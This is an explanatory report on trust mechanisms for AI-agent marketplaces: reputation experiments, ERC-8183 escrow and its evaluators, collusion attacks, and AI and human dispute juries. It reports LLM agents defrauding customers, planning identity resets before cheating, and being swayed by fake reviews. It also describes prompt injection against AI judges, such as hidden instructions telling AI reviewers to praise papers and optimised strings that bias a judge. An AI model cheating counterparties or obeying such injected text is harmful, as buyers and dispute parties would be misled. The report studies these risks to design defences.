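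In one version of the market, buyers could only leave positive or negative ratings. In the other, sellers could also back a claim with a deposit, called a warrant. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1, and a seller who had falsely called a product good then lost $8. If buyers challenge a share q of false claims, lying under a warrant earns an average of 6 − 8q dollars, which is less than the $4 from honest work when q is more than a quarter.

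Over five runs of each version, warrants cut the average number of counterfeit sales from 45.8 to 14.0. Total sales also rose, so the counterfeit share fell even more sharply, from about 13% to 3%. Sellers' profits rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the set-up. In further runs, sellers could communicate and received messages about rising fees, a price war or debts. With ratings alone, counterfeit sales averaged 7 to 10 per run, fewer than in the original market even with warrants. Adding warrants cut them to 0 or 1 when the messages were about fees or debts, but made little difference during the price war (8.0 against 9.8). The simulation also stores every product's true quality, so challenges are always decided correctly.

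Reputation alone did less in a market for expert services, where customers can't tell what they need. For instance, a mechanic can sell an unnecessary repair. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) found that reputation had mixed effects on the experts' honesty. Experts tended to defraud customers unless the prompt told them to care about others, and repeated dealings did not improve this. Customers chose experts by price and ignored whether an expert had a reason to cheat.

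Differences in design may explain why this result differs from RepuNet's. RepuNet's agents judged every partner and could drop the bad ones, and half of the agents had altruistic prompts. A dishonest expert has no reason to change if customers keep coming back for a low price.

### Do buying agents use ratings?

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) looked at how buyers deal with fake sellers. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One cheat controlled none, three, six or nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones in varied writing styles. Buyers saw a few listings at a time, along with the share of positive votes among each seller's last ten. Gemini 3 Flash ran the sellers, and the study compared Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 as buyers, with three runs per setting.

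The buyers avoided most of the fraud. With three fake sellers, the cheat took less than 5% of revenue. With nine fake sellers, it took 10% to 17%, even though it controlled three-quarters of the sellers. Honest trade also fell, because buyers made about 6 bids per round instead of 10.

Buyers did not use the ratings consistently, although honest sellers had nearly perfect scores and fake ones fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Prompting Gemini buyers to compare price, description and reputation reduced the cheat's share of revenue by about 30% when half the sellers were fake. Operators could add such a prompt at almost no cost.

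*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Microsoft researchers, tests whether fake praise sways agents that order meals or hire contractors. Its market has no rating system, so dishonest businesses put invented reviews and awards in their own descriptions, such as a claim to have 50,000 satisfied customers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash largely ignored such claims. Two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, sent more money to the businesses that made them.

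Fake reviews that appear to come from many independent sources are harder to dismiss than a restaurant's praise of itself. In March 2026, a television investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted many false expert reviews, rankings and customer comments about it online. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) describes this as manufacturing "a reputation out of nothing" and introduces a test of whether agents can recover after reading such material.

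### Taking the first offer

A good rating can't help a seller if the buyer never considers its offer. In Bansal and colleagues' market, agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some tests. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 was hiring a contractor, but it still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

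Taking the first offer saves time and does no harm if all the offers are equally good, but the agents also did worse when they had more to choose from. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept an early, poor offer.

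Newer studies still have to account for agents' preference for options that come first. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how much extra an agent will pay because of a marketing message, reports that this preference is strong. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, draws conclusions about a model's preferences only after tests show that the order of offers isn't driving its choices.

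An experiment on ratings therefore has to shuffle the order in which options appear. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) does this in a mock online shop that also randomizes prices, ratings and reviews. In a real market, a simple remedy would be to collect offers for a fixed time and show them to the buyer together.

### What happens when names are cheap

Most of these results assume that an agent has to live with its record.

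| Experiment | Models | Runs | Can an agent get a new name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, with checks on two others | 5 per game | No |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o | 5 per model | No |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 per set of rules | No |
| Lei and colleagues | GPT-4o | 5 per version | Some sellers re-entered the market |
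| Karten and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.4 | 3 per setting | Yes, by a built-in rule |

Neither a fined firm in the collusion experiment nor an agent that cheated in RepuNet could start again under a new identity. These experiments support using reputation and penalties inside a company or a closed marketplace, where somebody controls who joins, but they provide much less evidence about an open registry.

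Agents may well use new names if they can. Lei and colleagues questioned their AI sellers before each decision and detected plans to reset their identities in 63% of cases. Every seller planned to cheat before leaving the market. Nobody had told the sellers to do either, but the questions may have suggested these plans, and a stated plan is weaker evidence than an action.

In the used-car market, the cheat dropped any identity whose score fell below 0.3 and replaced it with a new one that started at 0.8. The researchers wrote this rule into the simulation, so it doesn't show that a model would think of it. New identities started well above the 0.4 to 0.5 of a typical fake seller, so newcomers didn't have to earn a good score. Starting new sellers at 0.3 instead would test whether a low starting score protects buyers and how much business honest newcomers would lose.

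## How is payment held until the work is judged?

A buyer who knows nothing about a seller can protect herself with escrow, which holds her money until an evaluator named in advance approves the work. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for Ethereum and similar blockchains, describes a smart contract that does this for agents. Crapis works at the Ethereum Foundation and also helped write ERC-8004. The other three authors are from Virtuals Protocol, a platform where people launch AI agents that can hire one another.

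Virtuals already had an escrow system, the Agent Commerce Protocol. Each job goes through a request, a negotiation, a payment into escrow and an evaluation. ERC-8183, from February 2026, turns a similar design into a standard that any platform can use.

### A $50 order

Suppose the travel writer orders a new table of 3,000 swimming pools for $50. Her agent creates a job with a description, a deadline and the address of an evaluator, which nobody can change afterwards. The agent then pays the $50 into the contract. The seller compiles the table and submits its hash, and the evaluator judges the work.

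A job has four states, and only certain parties can act in each:

| State | Who can act |
|---|---|
| Open | The buyer or seller sets the price. The buyer chooses a seller, pays into escrow or cancels. |
| Funded | The seller submits work. The evaluator can reject the job early. After the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund. |
| Submitted | The evaluator approves or rejects. After the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund. |
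| Terminal | Nobody. The job has ended as completed, rejected or expired. |

When the writer's agent pays, it must state the price it expects, so that the seller can't raise the price at the last moment. The standard's sample code leaves out this check and lets only the seller set the price. Buyers who used a copy of that code could pay more than they agreed to, up to the amount they had authorised the contract to take.

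### Accepted, rejected or expired

The standard allows the platform to charge a fee, and the sample code adds one for the evaluator. If each is 2%, the $50 goes to these parties:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The evaluator approves the table | The evaluator rejects the table | The deadline passes and somebody triggers the refund |
| Writer gets back | $0 | $50 | $50 |
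| Seller receives | $48 | $0 | $0 |
| Platform and evaluator receive | $1 each | $0 | $0 |
| Record of the decision | The evaluator's address and, optionally, a hash of its reasons | The same | None |

In all three cases, the blockchain also keeps the parties' addresses, the price and the hash of any work the seller submitted. The contract doesn't read the evaluator's reasons, so an approval releases the money even if the evaluator gives none.

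The basic contract can't split the payment, so the evaluator has to award the seller the whole $50 or nothing. If 2,700 of the 3,000 rows were correct, a human arbitrator might award $45. Rejecting the work also doesn't return the table to the seller. The parties arrange delivery themselves, so if the writer's agent has already downloaded the file, the writer keeps both the file and the $50.

The sample code pays the evaluator only when it approves, which gives it a small incentive to pass bad work. A flat fee for either verdict would remove that incentive.

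Expiry protects the writer if the seller disappears, but it can hurt an honest seller, because the writer also gets her money back if the seller delivers on time and the evaluator never responds. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve systems and standards for agent commerce. It found that neither Virtuals' system nor ERC-8183 guarantees that a seller can get properly done work accepted, because neither offers a way around an evaluator that refuses to approve it.

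In the sample code, an evaluator can still approve the work after the deadline if nobody has claimed the refund, so who gets the $50 depends on whether the approval or the refund claim comes first.

### One evaluator and no appeal

After the seller submits the table, the evaluator's decision is final. Crapis and colleagues state that the standard has no dispute resolution or arbitration.

Crapis and colleagues give several reasons for this simple design. The writer can't take back her money once the seller has started work, and the deadline keeps it from being stuck forever. A small contract is also easier to build and combine with other tools. Developers can add "hooks", separate contracts that run before or after a step, for instance to collect bids or turn away sellers with poor ratings. The evaluator can itself be a contract that counts votes or checks a cryptographic proof. For valuable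 jobs, Crapis and colleagues recommend relying on evaluators' reputations or stakes.

A shared standard could also help sellers change platforms. The cryptocurrency publication Bankless argues that without one, every marketplace will write its own escrow rules and agents won't be able to take their track records from one marketplace to another.

Hooks can be dangerous for sellers, because the buyer chooses them. A dishonest buyer could choose one that blocks approval until the deadline, then collect the refund. The sample code allows only hooks that the contract's administrator has approved, which helps if the administrator checks them carefully.

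Several developers criticised the draft in its discussion thread, *ERC-8183*. Two objected that it describes ordinary escrow, with nothing specific to AI agents. One of them also argued that payment should be the default, with extra steps only when somebody complains, because most jobs should go well.

Another developer, who works on a rival escrow system called Alkahest, found the standard too restrictive. It fixes how the parties agree on a price, though they may prefer to negotiate elsewhere. It also ends the job at the first rejection, so the seller can't fix a small mistake and resubmit, and the buyer can't offer the same escrow to someone else. He also worried that well-funded organisations were using Ethereum's standards process to make their own products look like neutral public infrastructure.

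The objection about rejections seems the most important in practice. A table of 3,000 pools will probably contain some errors that the seller could fix in an hour. Under ERC-8183, the evaluator has to accept those errors or make both sides start a new job.

### When the evaluator is the seller

The most serious concern in the thread is collusion. A developer of ERC-8210, a draft standard for insuring agents' work, described an attack that had been pointed out by someone at RNWY, a service that scores agents (*ERC-8183*). One person uses two addresses to act as both seller and evaluator. They submit an empty file as the seller, approve it from the second address and collect the money. The blockchain then shows a normal completed job.

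The writer names the evaluator, so the cheat first has to persuade her to choose the second address, for example by offering a cheap checking service with many fake good ratings. The fraud could also improve the seller's reputation, because Crapis and colleagues recommend treating each completed job as a positive signal in ERC-8004.

The buyer can cheat too. ERC-8183 lets the writer be her own evaluator, so she could receive a good table, reject it and take back her $50. A seller can refuse jobs where the buyer and evaluator have the same address, and a smart contract can require different addresses. The writer can get around both checks by using a second address as the evaluator, because neither check shows who controls an address.

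The ERC-8210 developer did not consider this a flaw in ERC-8183, since other software could check for it, but he wanted the standard to state explicitly the assumption that the parties are independent. This warning would be useful because a buyer might otherwise take a third address as proof of a third person.

### Stakes, lotteries and insurance

Developers in the thread suggested several defences. Demsys, which is building an escrow system on ERC-8183, draws evaluators at random from people who have put up stakes. A larger stake gives a better chance of selection, and newcomers wait about 24 hours before joining the draw. This prevents the writer from appointing herself, and a dishonest seller can't count on getting its own evaluator.

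A seller can still exploit the lottery if it secretly controls some of the stakes in the pool. With 10% of them, its own evaluator will get about one job in ten. Demsys's system draws the evaluator when the buyer funds the job, so the seller can learn the result before doing any work. It could deliver good tables for nine jobs and an empty file for the one its own evaluator will judge. Drawing the evaluator after the seller submits the work would make this much riskier for the seller.

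Demsys plans to draw again if the lottery picks the seller's own address as evaluator. The ERC-8210 developer suggested a limit of about three attempts, after which the job would fail with a public notice that the pool was too small. Redrawing won't catch a seller that uses a separate address for evaluating.

Somebody has to decide that an evaluator cheated before it can lose its deposit, as with sellers' stakes. Neither the lottery nor the basic escrow contract makes that decision.

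Another suggestion is a standard way to ask scoring services whether two addresses look independent. Such a service could check whether the same wallet funded both, though this would be no more reliable than using funding links to find fake reviewers.

Several evaluators are harder to bribe than one and can reduce honest mistakes. AgentBond would let two out of three reviewers settle a dispute after comparing the seller's instructions, program and output (*ERC-8183*). If each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But extra reviewers hardly help if all three are AI models that rely on the same false website.

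ThoughtProof, a company that sells AI verification, gave 50 clear cases and 50 borderline ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek Chat to test how often they agreed. The models all agreed on 49 of the clear cases but disagreed on 10 of the borderline ones. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek Chat were almost equally strict, so ThoughtProof acknowledged that it had effectively tested two levels of strictness, not three. The test was small and mainly measured agreement rather than accuracy.

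Insurance would compensate the writer after the evaluator has decided. Under ERC-8210, agents lock up collateral, and a claims resolver separate from the evaluator decides whether to pay a victim. If the evaluator has lost its stake for misconduct, the victim can use that as evidence. The ERC-8210 developer advised against paying such claims automatically, because evaluators can lose their stakes for reasons unrelated to the victim's job (*ERC-8183*).

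The developer planned to extend the cover to collusion between seller and evaluator. The evaluator may still have its stake then, so the writer would need other evidence. There would also have to be enough collateral to pay her. Another proposal would add an arbitrator above the evaluator, but this leaves open who would appoint the arbitrator and whether anyone would have to obey it.

### Four kinds of evaluator

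An evaluator can be a person, a program that measures something, or a language model that compares the work with a pass mark. It can also be an optimistic oracle, a system that accepts a claim about the outside world unless someone challenges it in time.

| Evaluator | Work it suits | How it could fail with the swimming-pool table |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Results with a clear numerical test | It counts 3,000 rows and approves invented fees |
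| Person | Work that needs judgement or outside enquiries | A careful check costs more than the fee |
| Language model | Varied work that needs a quick, cheap opinion | It accepts fees that look plausible |
| Optimistic oracle | Work that is usually good and that somebody will inspect | Nobody objects before time runs out |

Programs work best when the order is precise. Crapis and colleagues give the example of an agent that exchanges one digital currency for another. A hook can refuse the submission unless the agent deposits the right amount of the new currency. The writer's order is harder to test this way because no program can tell from the table alone whether a pool has closed.

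A person could phone the pools, but 30 three-minute calls take an hour and a half, and nobody would do that for the $1 fee in the example. The fee has to reflect the cost of checking the work, which may have little to do with the work's price. A thorough human check of a $50 table could easily cost more than the table.

Language models are much cheaper, so many builders will probably choose them. ThoughtProof's evaluator queries at least three models and approves the work only if their consensus score is 0.7 or higher. A seller may try to raise the score without improving the work. Sun and colleagues warn that wording controlled by one party can change an honest agent's verdict even when the facts stay the same. In the writer's case, the seller might add a note to the file saying that it had phoned every pool.

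The operator of another agent marketplace, which had run without ERC-8183 since December 2025, wrote in the thread that the marketplace used an AI coordinator as its evaluator. The coordinator had needed many revisions to become reliable for research and creative work. The marketplace also had to screen agents by trust score, because open tasks quickly filled with low-effort submissions.

Some evaluators may not look at the work. The builder of Agent Health Monitor, one of the first evaluators to join Demsys's trial, planned to judge work by looking up a grade for an agent's wallet, based partly on the wallet's solvency and history. A seller whose wallet had a good grade could pass that check even if it delivered an empty file.

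### UMA's bonds and challenges

BNB Chain, the organisation behind the BSC blockchain, first built its version of ERC-8183 around an optimistic oracle called UMA. The prediction market Polymarket uses UMA to decide which bets have won. An early version of BNB Chain's *BNBAgent SDK*, a software kit for developers, describes these steps:

1. The seller submits its work, claims that it meets the order and puts up a bond.
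2. Anyone can challenge the claim within 30 minutes by putting up a bond too.
3. If nobody does, the seller can collect its payment and gets its bond back.
4. If somebody does, holders of UMA's digital token vote on the claim, which takes about 48 to 72 hours.
5. If the voters support the seller, it receives the payment. If they don't, the buyer gets a refund and the seller loses its bond.

The bonds discourage both false claims and frivolous challenges. Suppose each bond is $100 and the winner of a dispute receives half of the loser's bond, as is usual with UMA. The writer gains $100 from challenging a bad table if she wins (her $50 payment back and half of the seller's bond) and loses her $100 bond if she doesn't, so a challenge is worthwhile only if she has a better than even chance of winning. She also needs $100 available for the bond to dispute a $50 payment.

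Thirty minutes may be enough for an agent to compare the table with the pools' websites, but not for a person to phone many of the pools. After a challenge, the token holders still need evidence about the pools, and they have little reason to investigate a $50 order themselves.

BNB Chain's trial ran on a test network, where tokens have no real value, and used a substitute for the UMA vote to settle disputes, so it did not test how well UMA's voters would judge. The version of the kit released on 2 April 2026 still used UMA (PyPI), but by 28 April BNB Chain's *APEX v1 · Design* (2026) had replaced it with a list of approved voters.

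In the new version, the seller pays no bond and the buyer can dispute for free. In the document's example, the buyer has three days after delivery to object, and three votes to reject the work are enough for a refund. With fewer, the seller can collect the payment, even if the buyer objected.

BNB Chain adopted this last rule after an audit. Under the previous rule, a buyer could block payment with a free complaint and collect a refund at the deadline, even if no voter agreed. The new rule protects sellers from this, but makes buyers depend on voters who have no stake and receive no fee. BNB Chain recommends having at least three times as many voters as the number needed to reject, which is nine in this example. If each voter has a one-in-five chance of examining a dispute in time, at least three will examine it in only about 26% of cases.

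Buyers also need to complain early, because the voters' three days start when the seller delivers, not when the buyer objects. A complaint in the last hour leaves the voters less than an hour to examine the work. Any three voters could also collude to reject good work and give a buyer repeated refunds.

BNB Chain's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when too few voters respond. According to the design document, which is labeled authoritative, the seller gets the money if it collects before the deadline. *APEX Contracts* says the job stays pending until the buyer can claim a refund. Anyone with money at stake would need to check the deployed contract to see which rule applies.

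In August 2025, UMA also moved to let only approved parties propose outcomes for Polymarket's bets, according to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025). Approved lists can keep out careless or dishonest participants, but somebody has to choose who is on them.

### How much has run with real money

Nobody seems to have published reliable figures on how many ERC-8183 jobs have involved real money, how much the contracts hold or how often evaluators reject work.

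Much of the early activity took place on test networks. In March 2026, BNB Chain's *BNBAgent SDK* (2026) announced the "first live implementation" of the standard, though only on a test network. The main-network launch followed on 18 May, and BNB Chain's announcement (2026) gave no usage figures. Demsys also ran its first complete job on a test network. The trial showed that the software worked, but evaluators could get the tokens for their stakes for free, so it did not show that losing a stake would deter anyone.

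In the thread, Demsys's developer congratulated another builder on the first "production" deployment they knew of (*ERC-8183*). ThoughtProof wrote that it had put an evaluator contract on Base's main network, though this doesn't show that anyone has used it.

Virtuals reported more than $3 million in transactions and over 20,000 agents on its own platform before it proposed the standard, according to Value The Markets' *Understanding ERC-8183*. Those figures don't show how much of the money went through escrow.

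Direct payments are easier to track than payments held until the work is judged. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reports 75 million x402 transactions worth $24 million over 30 days. The data company Dune has a table of agent payments that covers x402 and another payment protocol, but not ERC-8183.

Anyone could count the jobs on an escrow contract, because the blockchain records each change of state. But a simple rejection rate would be misleading. ERC-8183 uses "rejected" both for work that an evaluator turned down and for orders that a buyer cancelled before paying. "Expired" can mean that the seller never delivered or that the evaluator never answered. Someone reading the records can tell these cases apart, but not whether the seller delivered a good table or approved their own empty file through a second address.

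## Who settles a dispute between agents, and is the ruling binding?

Suppose the evaluator approves the travel writer's $50 table, even though hundreds of the pools in it have closed. She can't appeal under ERC-8183, so she needs another way to get her money back. If she and the seller agreed to it beforehand, she can take the dispute to a panel of AI models, a jury of people who hold a digital token, or an established arbitration body. If she paid by card, she can ask her bank to reverse the payment.

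A ruling from an AI panel or a jury of token holders usually controls only the money in escrow. Enforcing an arbitrator's award against the seller's other property requires a court, and the court has to know who the seller is.

| Route | Who decides | What a ruling controls | Main difficulty in a $50 dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI jury | Several AI models, by majority | Money in escrow | The models may share a mistake |
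| Token-holding jury | People drawn at random, who put up a stake | Money in escrow | Jurors earn too little to investigate |
| Established arbitration | An arbitrator under rules both sides accepted | The loser's property, once a court confirms the award | The fees exceed the claim |
| Card dispute | The two banks, then the card network | The card payment | It seldom covers mistakes by the buyer's own agent |

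### Internet Court

The GenLayer Foundation and 26 companies launched Internet Court on 10 July 2026. GenLayer is a blockchain project whose smart contracts can query language models. According to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026), the new standard joins existing tools: ERC-8004 for identity, A2A for negotiation, ERC-8183 for contracts, x402 for payment, and GenLayer for disputes, alongside Kleros's human juries and the UMA oracle. The article discloses a business link to a company it covers.

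An earlier set of instructions for agents, Internet Court's *internetcourt* (2026), shows how a case works:

1. The writer's agent creates an agreement and deposits the $50, which makes it Party A. The agreement contains a statement in plain language for the jury to judge, guidelines on how to judge it, and rules on what evidence each side may submit. The seller's agent accepts as Party B.
2. After delivery, each agent proposes a winner. If they name the same one, the contract closes the case without a jury.
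3. If they disagree, either can raise a dispute. Each side then gets one submission, in plain text without files or links.
4. The AI jury finds for Party A, for Party B, or "undetermined" if the evidence is too thin.
5. The winner collects the whole deposit. The jury cannot split it.

Evidence must be able to prove or disprove the statement. According to the instructions, "The work was good" is too vague, and a better statement would be, for example, that a dataset has at least 10,000 labelled examples and is more than 95% accurate. Party A wins if the evidence supports the statement, so the writer's statement could be "More than 100 of the 3,000 pools had closed before delivery."

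The sample agreement suits a seller who is putting up a deposit, because Party A both deposits the money and supplies the proof of delivery. If a buyer copied it to hold her payment, a verdict that the work was good would send the money back to her instead of to the seller.

The third verdict, "undetermined", also favours one side. Under the sample guidelines, the jury should lean towards it when the evidence is ambiguous, and it means that neither party prevails. But the contract then pays Party A, so a buyer who created the agreement could keep both the table and the $50 by making the evidence confusing enough.

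The jury consists of validators, operators who each run an AI model for GenLayer. According to GenLayer, a lead validator proposes a result, and the others work through the case separately and submit encrypted votes. They reveal the votes later, so none can copy another's, and a majority decides.

Anyone can then appeal by posting a bond before a deadline. GenLayer's *Appeals Process* explains that new validators join the original ones and first decide whether to reopen the case. If they reopen it, a new leader proposes a result and the whole group votes. Each further round doubles the number of validators, until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part. Appellants earn a reward if they are right and may lose the bond if they are wrong.

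The writer may not have been able to use this procedure in the March version of Internet Court. The instructions for that version list no appeal command, and agents there never deal with GenLayer directly.

### Promised capacity and decided cases

Unchained, a cryptocurrency podcast, says GenLayer can escalate a dispute to as many as 1,500 AI validators and return a verdict in minutes. That describes the system's design, and nobody seems to have published a count of the disputes it has decided with real money at stake.

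The March instructions used a test network and imitation dollars that anyone could create for free. GenLayer planned three test networks, the last a release candidate, followed by security audits and then a main network. Unchained's summary of its interview with GenLayer's Albert Castellana still describes the system's launch as a future event. There has been no sign of a main-network launch since, so Internet Court still appears to be in beta, although its founders invited any agent to adopt the standard immediately.

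GenLayer says a few projects already use its Studio in production. Studio is a centralised simulation of the network, so those projects' users would be relying on a single company rather than a jury of independent validators.

Circle, which issues the digital currency USDC, has a similar plan. Its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, described a project in which AI and human arbitrators would review an agent's disputed work and decide whether to release the payment. He did not present the project as available, according to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (October 2026).

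### Kleros pays jurors for agreeing

Kleros has used human jurors since 2018. Anyone who wants to serve buys its token, PNK, and stakes some in a court that handles a particular kind of dispute. The system draws jurors at random, usually three for a first hearing, and a bigger stake gives a better chance of selection. The jurors read the evidence online and vote. Those who vote for the winning side share the fees and receive tokens taken from those who didn't. Either party can pay for an appeal to a larger jury, and the final ruling determines which of the earlier jurors get paid.

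The idea behind Kleros is that jurors who can't consult one another will all look for an obvious answer, and that the truth is usually the most obvious one. In his slides *Closing the Justice Gap in the Metaverse Age*, Kleros's chief executive, Ast, promises that honest jurors will make money on average and that people who try to manipulate the system will lose money.

This fails when a juror knows something that the others are likely to miss. Suppose a juror phones some of the swimming pools and finds that many have closed. She expects the other two jurors to count the rows, and thinks each has an 80% chance of approving the table. A juror on the winning side earns $5 and one on the losing side forfeits $10. If she votes against the table, she has a 36% chance of being joined by at least one other juror and winning, so she loses $4.60 on average. If she votes for it, she gains $4.40 on average.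 Her fee also doesn't cover the hour she spent on the phone.

Appeals reduce the problem. If a juror expects a larger jury to examine the evidence more closely and side with her, voting honestly becomes the better choice. But the seller and the writer both know that an appeal over a $50 table could cost more than the table.

A briber can exploit the same payments, using a method that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described in 2015. The briber promises to pay jurors who vote for the wrong side slightly more than their usual reward, but only if that side loses. Each juror then does at least as well by voting for the wrong side, however the others vote. If they all reason this way, the wrong side wins and the briber owes nothing. The promise has to be credible, which a smart contract can ensure.

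GenLayer could have a similar weakness, depending on how it rewards validators. If validators earn more by agreeing with the majority, their safest choice is to run the same model as most others, and the panel loses the variety of models that is supposed to make it reliable.

### How good are AI judges?

Much of the best-known evidence on AI judges comes from models that are now old. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two chatbot answers was better. Excluding ties, it agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. But when the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, it gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. Today's models are much more capable, but a court that uses them should still run each case twice, swapping which side's evidence comes first.

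An arbitrator can be consistent and still judge badly. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a mock war-crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. GPT-4o's decisions followed precedent and were unaffected by how sympathetic the defendant was, while the judges' decisions showed roughly the opposite pattern. Two agents arguing over a dataset may well prefer GPT-4o's approach, but it would work poorly in a dispute over an order whose wording nobody had thought through.

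In a mock trial at the University of North Carolina, three different models unanimously acquitted a teenager. In the real case, the judge quickly convicted and an appeal court upheld the conviction, according to UNC's *AI jury finds teen not guilty* (2025). One case can't show which side erred, but it does show that a unanimous verdict from three models can differ from a court's.

Online shopping disputes are closer to the writer's problem. *CyberJurors* (2026) simulates the volunteer juries that some shopping platforms use and compares AI verdicts with real jurors' votes. It notes that these cases involve long, repetitive exchanges and pictures as well as text. An AI jury that matched the votes would save volunteers work, but the match would not show that either jury had found out whether the goods were faulty.

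GenLayer justifies its panels with Condorcet's jury theorem. Under the theorem, a majority of independent judges is more reliable than any one of them, provided each is right more often than wrong. But if each model errs in 10% of cases, and half of those are cases that every model gets wrong, even a panel of 1,500 validators can't bring the error rate below 5%. An appeal to a larger panel would then usually confirm the mistake.

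*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

A party can also hide instructions in its evidence. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing concealed text that told AI reviewers to give only positive reviews, some of it in white on a white background. Internet Court's plain-text rule prevents invisible lettering, but a sentence such as "the buyer has withdrawn this complaint" would still reach the jury. In a 2024 paper, Shi and colleagues used a computer to search for a string of words that makes an AI judge prefer the attacker's answer. The attack succeeded in most of their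 tests on open models.

Appeals offer limited protection here too, because the larger jury reads the same evidence. A better defence would be to let each side see the other's submissions and object before the jury votes. Under the March instructions, each party submits only once, so the writer couldn't answer anything the seller filed after she did.

### Terms an agent can find before it pays

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that has administered private arbitration for a century, is addressing the problem through contract terms. In June 2026, it and the technology company Integra Ledger introduced the Legal Context Protocol (LCP), a free standard meant to make the terms of an agent's deal "discoverable before the deal, provable afterward", according to the AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*.

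A seller publishes a small file at a fixed location on its website. The Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires only one entry in the file, and the file must lead to the seller's legal terms. The writer's agent fetches the file, reads the terms and decides whether to go ahead. A fuller sample file from the Legal Context Protocol also names the dispute rules, the place whose law applies, an address for complaints and the exact arbitration clause. It includes a hash of the terms, so the seller can't later produce a different version and claim the writer accepted it.

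The Legal Context Protocol has four levels. At *Level 1*, going ahead with a purchase after finding the terms counts as consent. At Level 3, the buyer signs the specific terms. Level 4 adds links to arbitration, escrow and other services.

The seller still writes the terms, so it could choose an arbitrator on another continent. An agent working quickly might accept a clause its principal would have refused. The writer could tell her agent never to agree to arbitration abroad, but LCP doesn't set that rule for her.

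Even a signed acceptance can be challenged. The Legal Context Protocol warns that a signature alone does not settle whether the agent had authority to sign. The protocol is still a draft standard.

Cost is the main obstacle to using traditional arbitration for agents, since a single case can easily cost hundreds of dollars in fees. For frequent small deals, the Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* suggests checking the work before payment, because resolving a dispute afterwards costs more than it is worth.

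AI could make arbitration cheaper. In November 2025, the AAA introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only in writing. The AI analyses the documents and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews and signs it. The human signature makes the award easier to defend in court.

### Two proposals for handling disputes

Two companies' founders have submitted dispute protocols to the IETF, the internet standards body. Both are individual drafts and have no official standing.

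*Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025) proposes a shared format for dispute paperwork. An agent files a claim with a dispute service, the other side responds, both submit evidence, and a panel of humans, AI models or both issues an award. Each piece of evidence carries a hash, a timestamp and a signature. Every step refers to the hash of the previous step, so anyone can detect a later change to the file. The panel writes its award in two versions, one that software can read and one for people.

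Under the protocol, the parties choose the rules of judgement and can opt for arbitration, mediation or a technical expert's decision. An expert is well suited to the draft's sample claim, in which a buyer wants $5,000 because a service took more than 200 milliseconds to respond. If the other side doesn't answer, the dispute service may rule anyway.

Kotecha's draft also describes a directory of judges. One sample entry is a GPT-4 arbitrator with 15,420 completed cases and a fairness score of 0.91. These figures only illustrate the format, and the draft gives no formula for the fairness score. A real service that advertised such a score would need to explain how it was measured. That version of the draft expired in April 2026.

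*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, which focuses on what a panel should decide. Stone mainly argues that proving what an agent did does not prove that it did what its principal asked. For example, a signed log can show that the seller opened 3,000 web pages and delivered a file at noon, but the writer may accept this and still object that the pools are closed.

ADRP therefore uses software to settle disputes that depend on signatures and permissions, such as a purchase that an agent made after the writer had cancelled its authority, and a panel to settle disputes about whether the work meets the order. To reduce the number of disputes that need a panel, the buyer attaches tests to the order beforehand. For the swimming-pool table, the buyer could attach a program that checks that every row has a fee, and a note that a reviewer should check whether the fees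 are accurate.

Under ADRP, an agent may flag a problem, but only its principal, or someone the principal has appointed, can file a dispute and pay the fee. Stone's reason is that the principals are the parties to the deal and their agents only carry it out. The rule also stops two agents from running up fees by filing disputes against each other.

The writer does have to pay attention. In disputes over $1,000 or less, she has 72 hours to file, and if she doesn't, the payment is usually released. That is manageable for one table, but much harder for someone whose agents place 200 orders a day.

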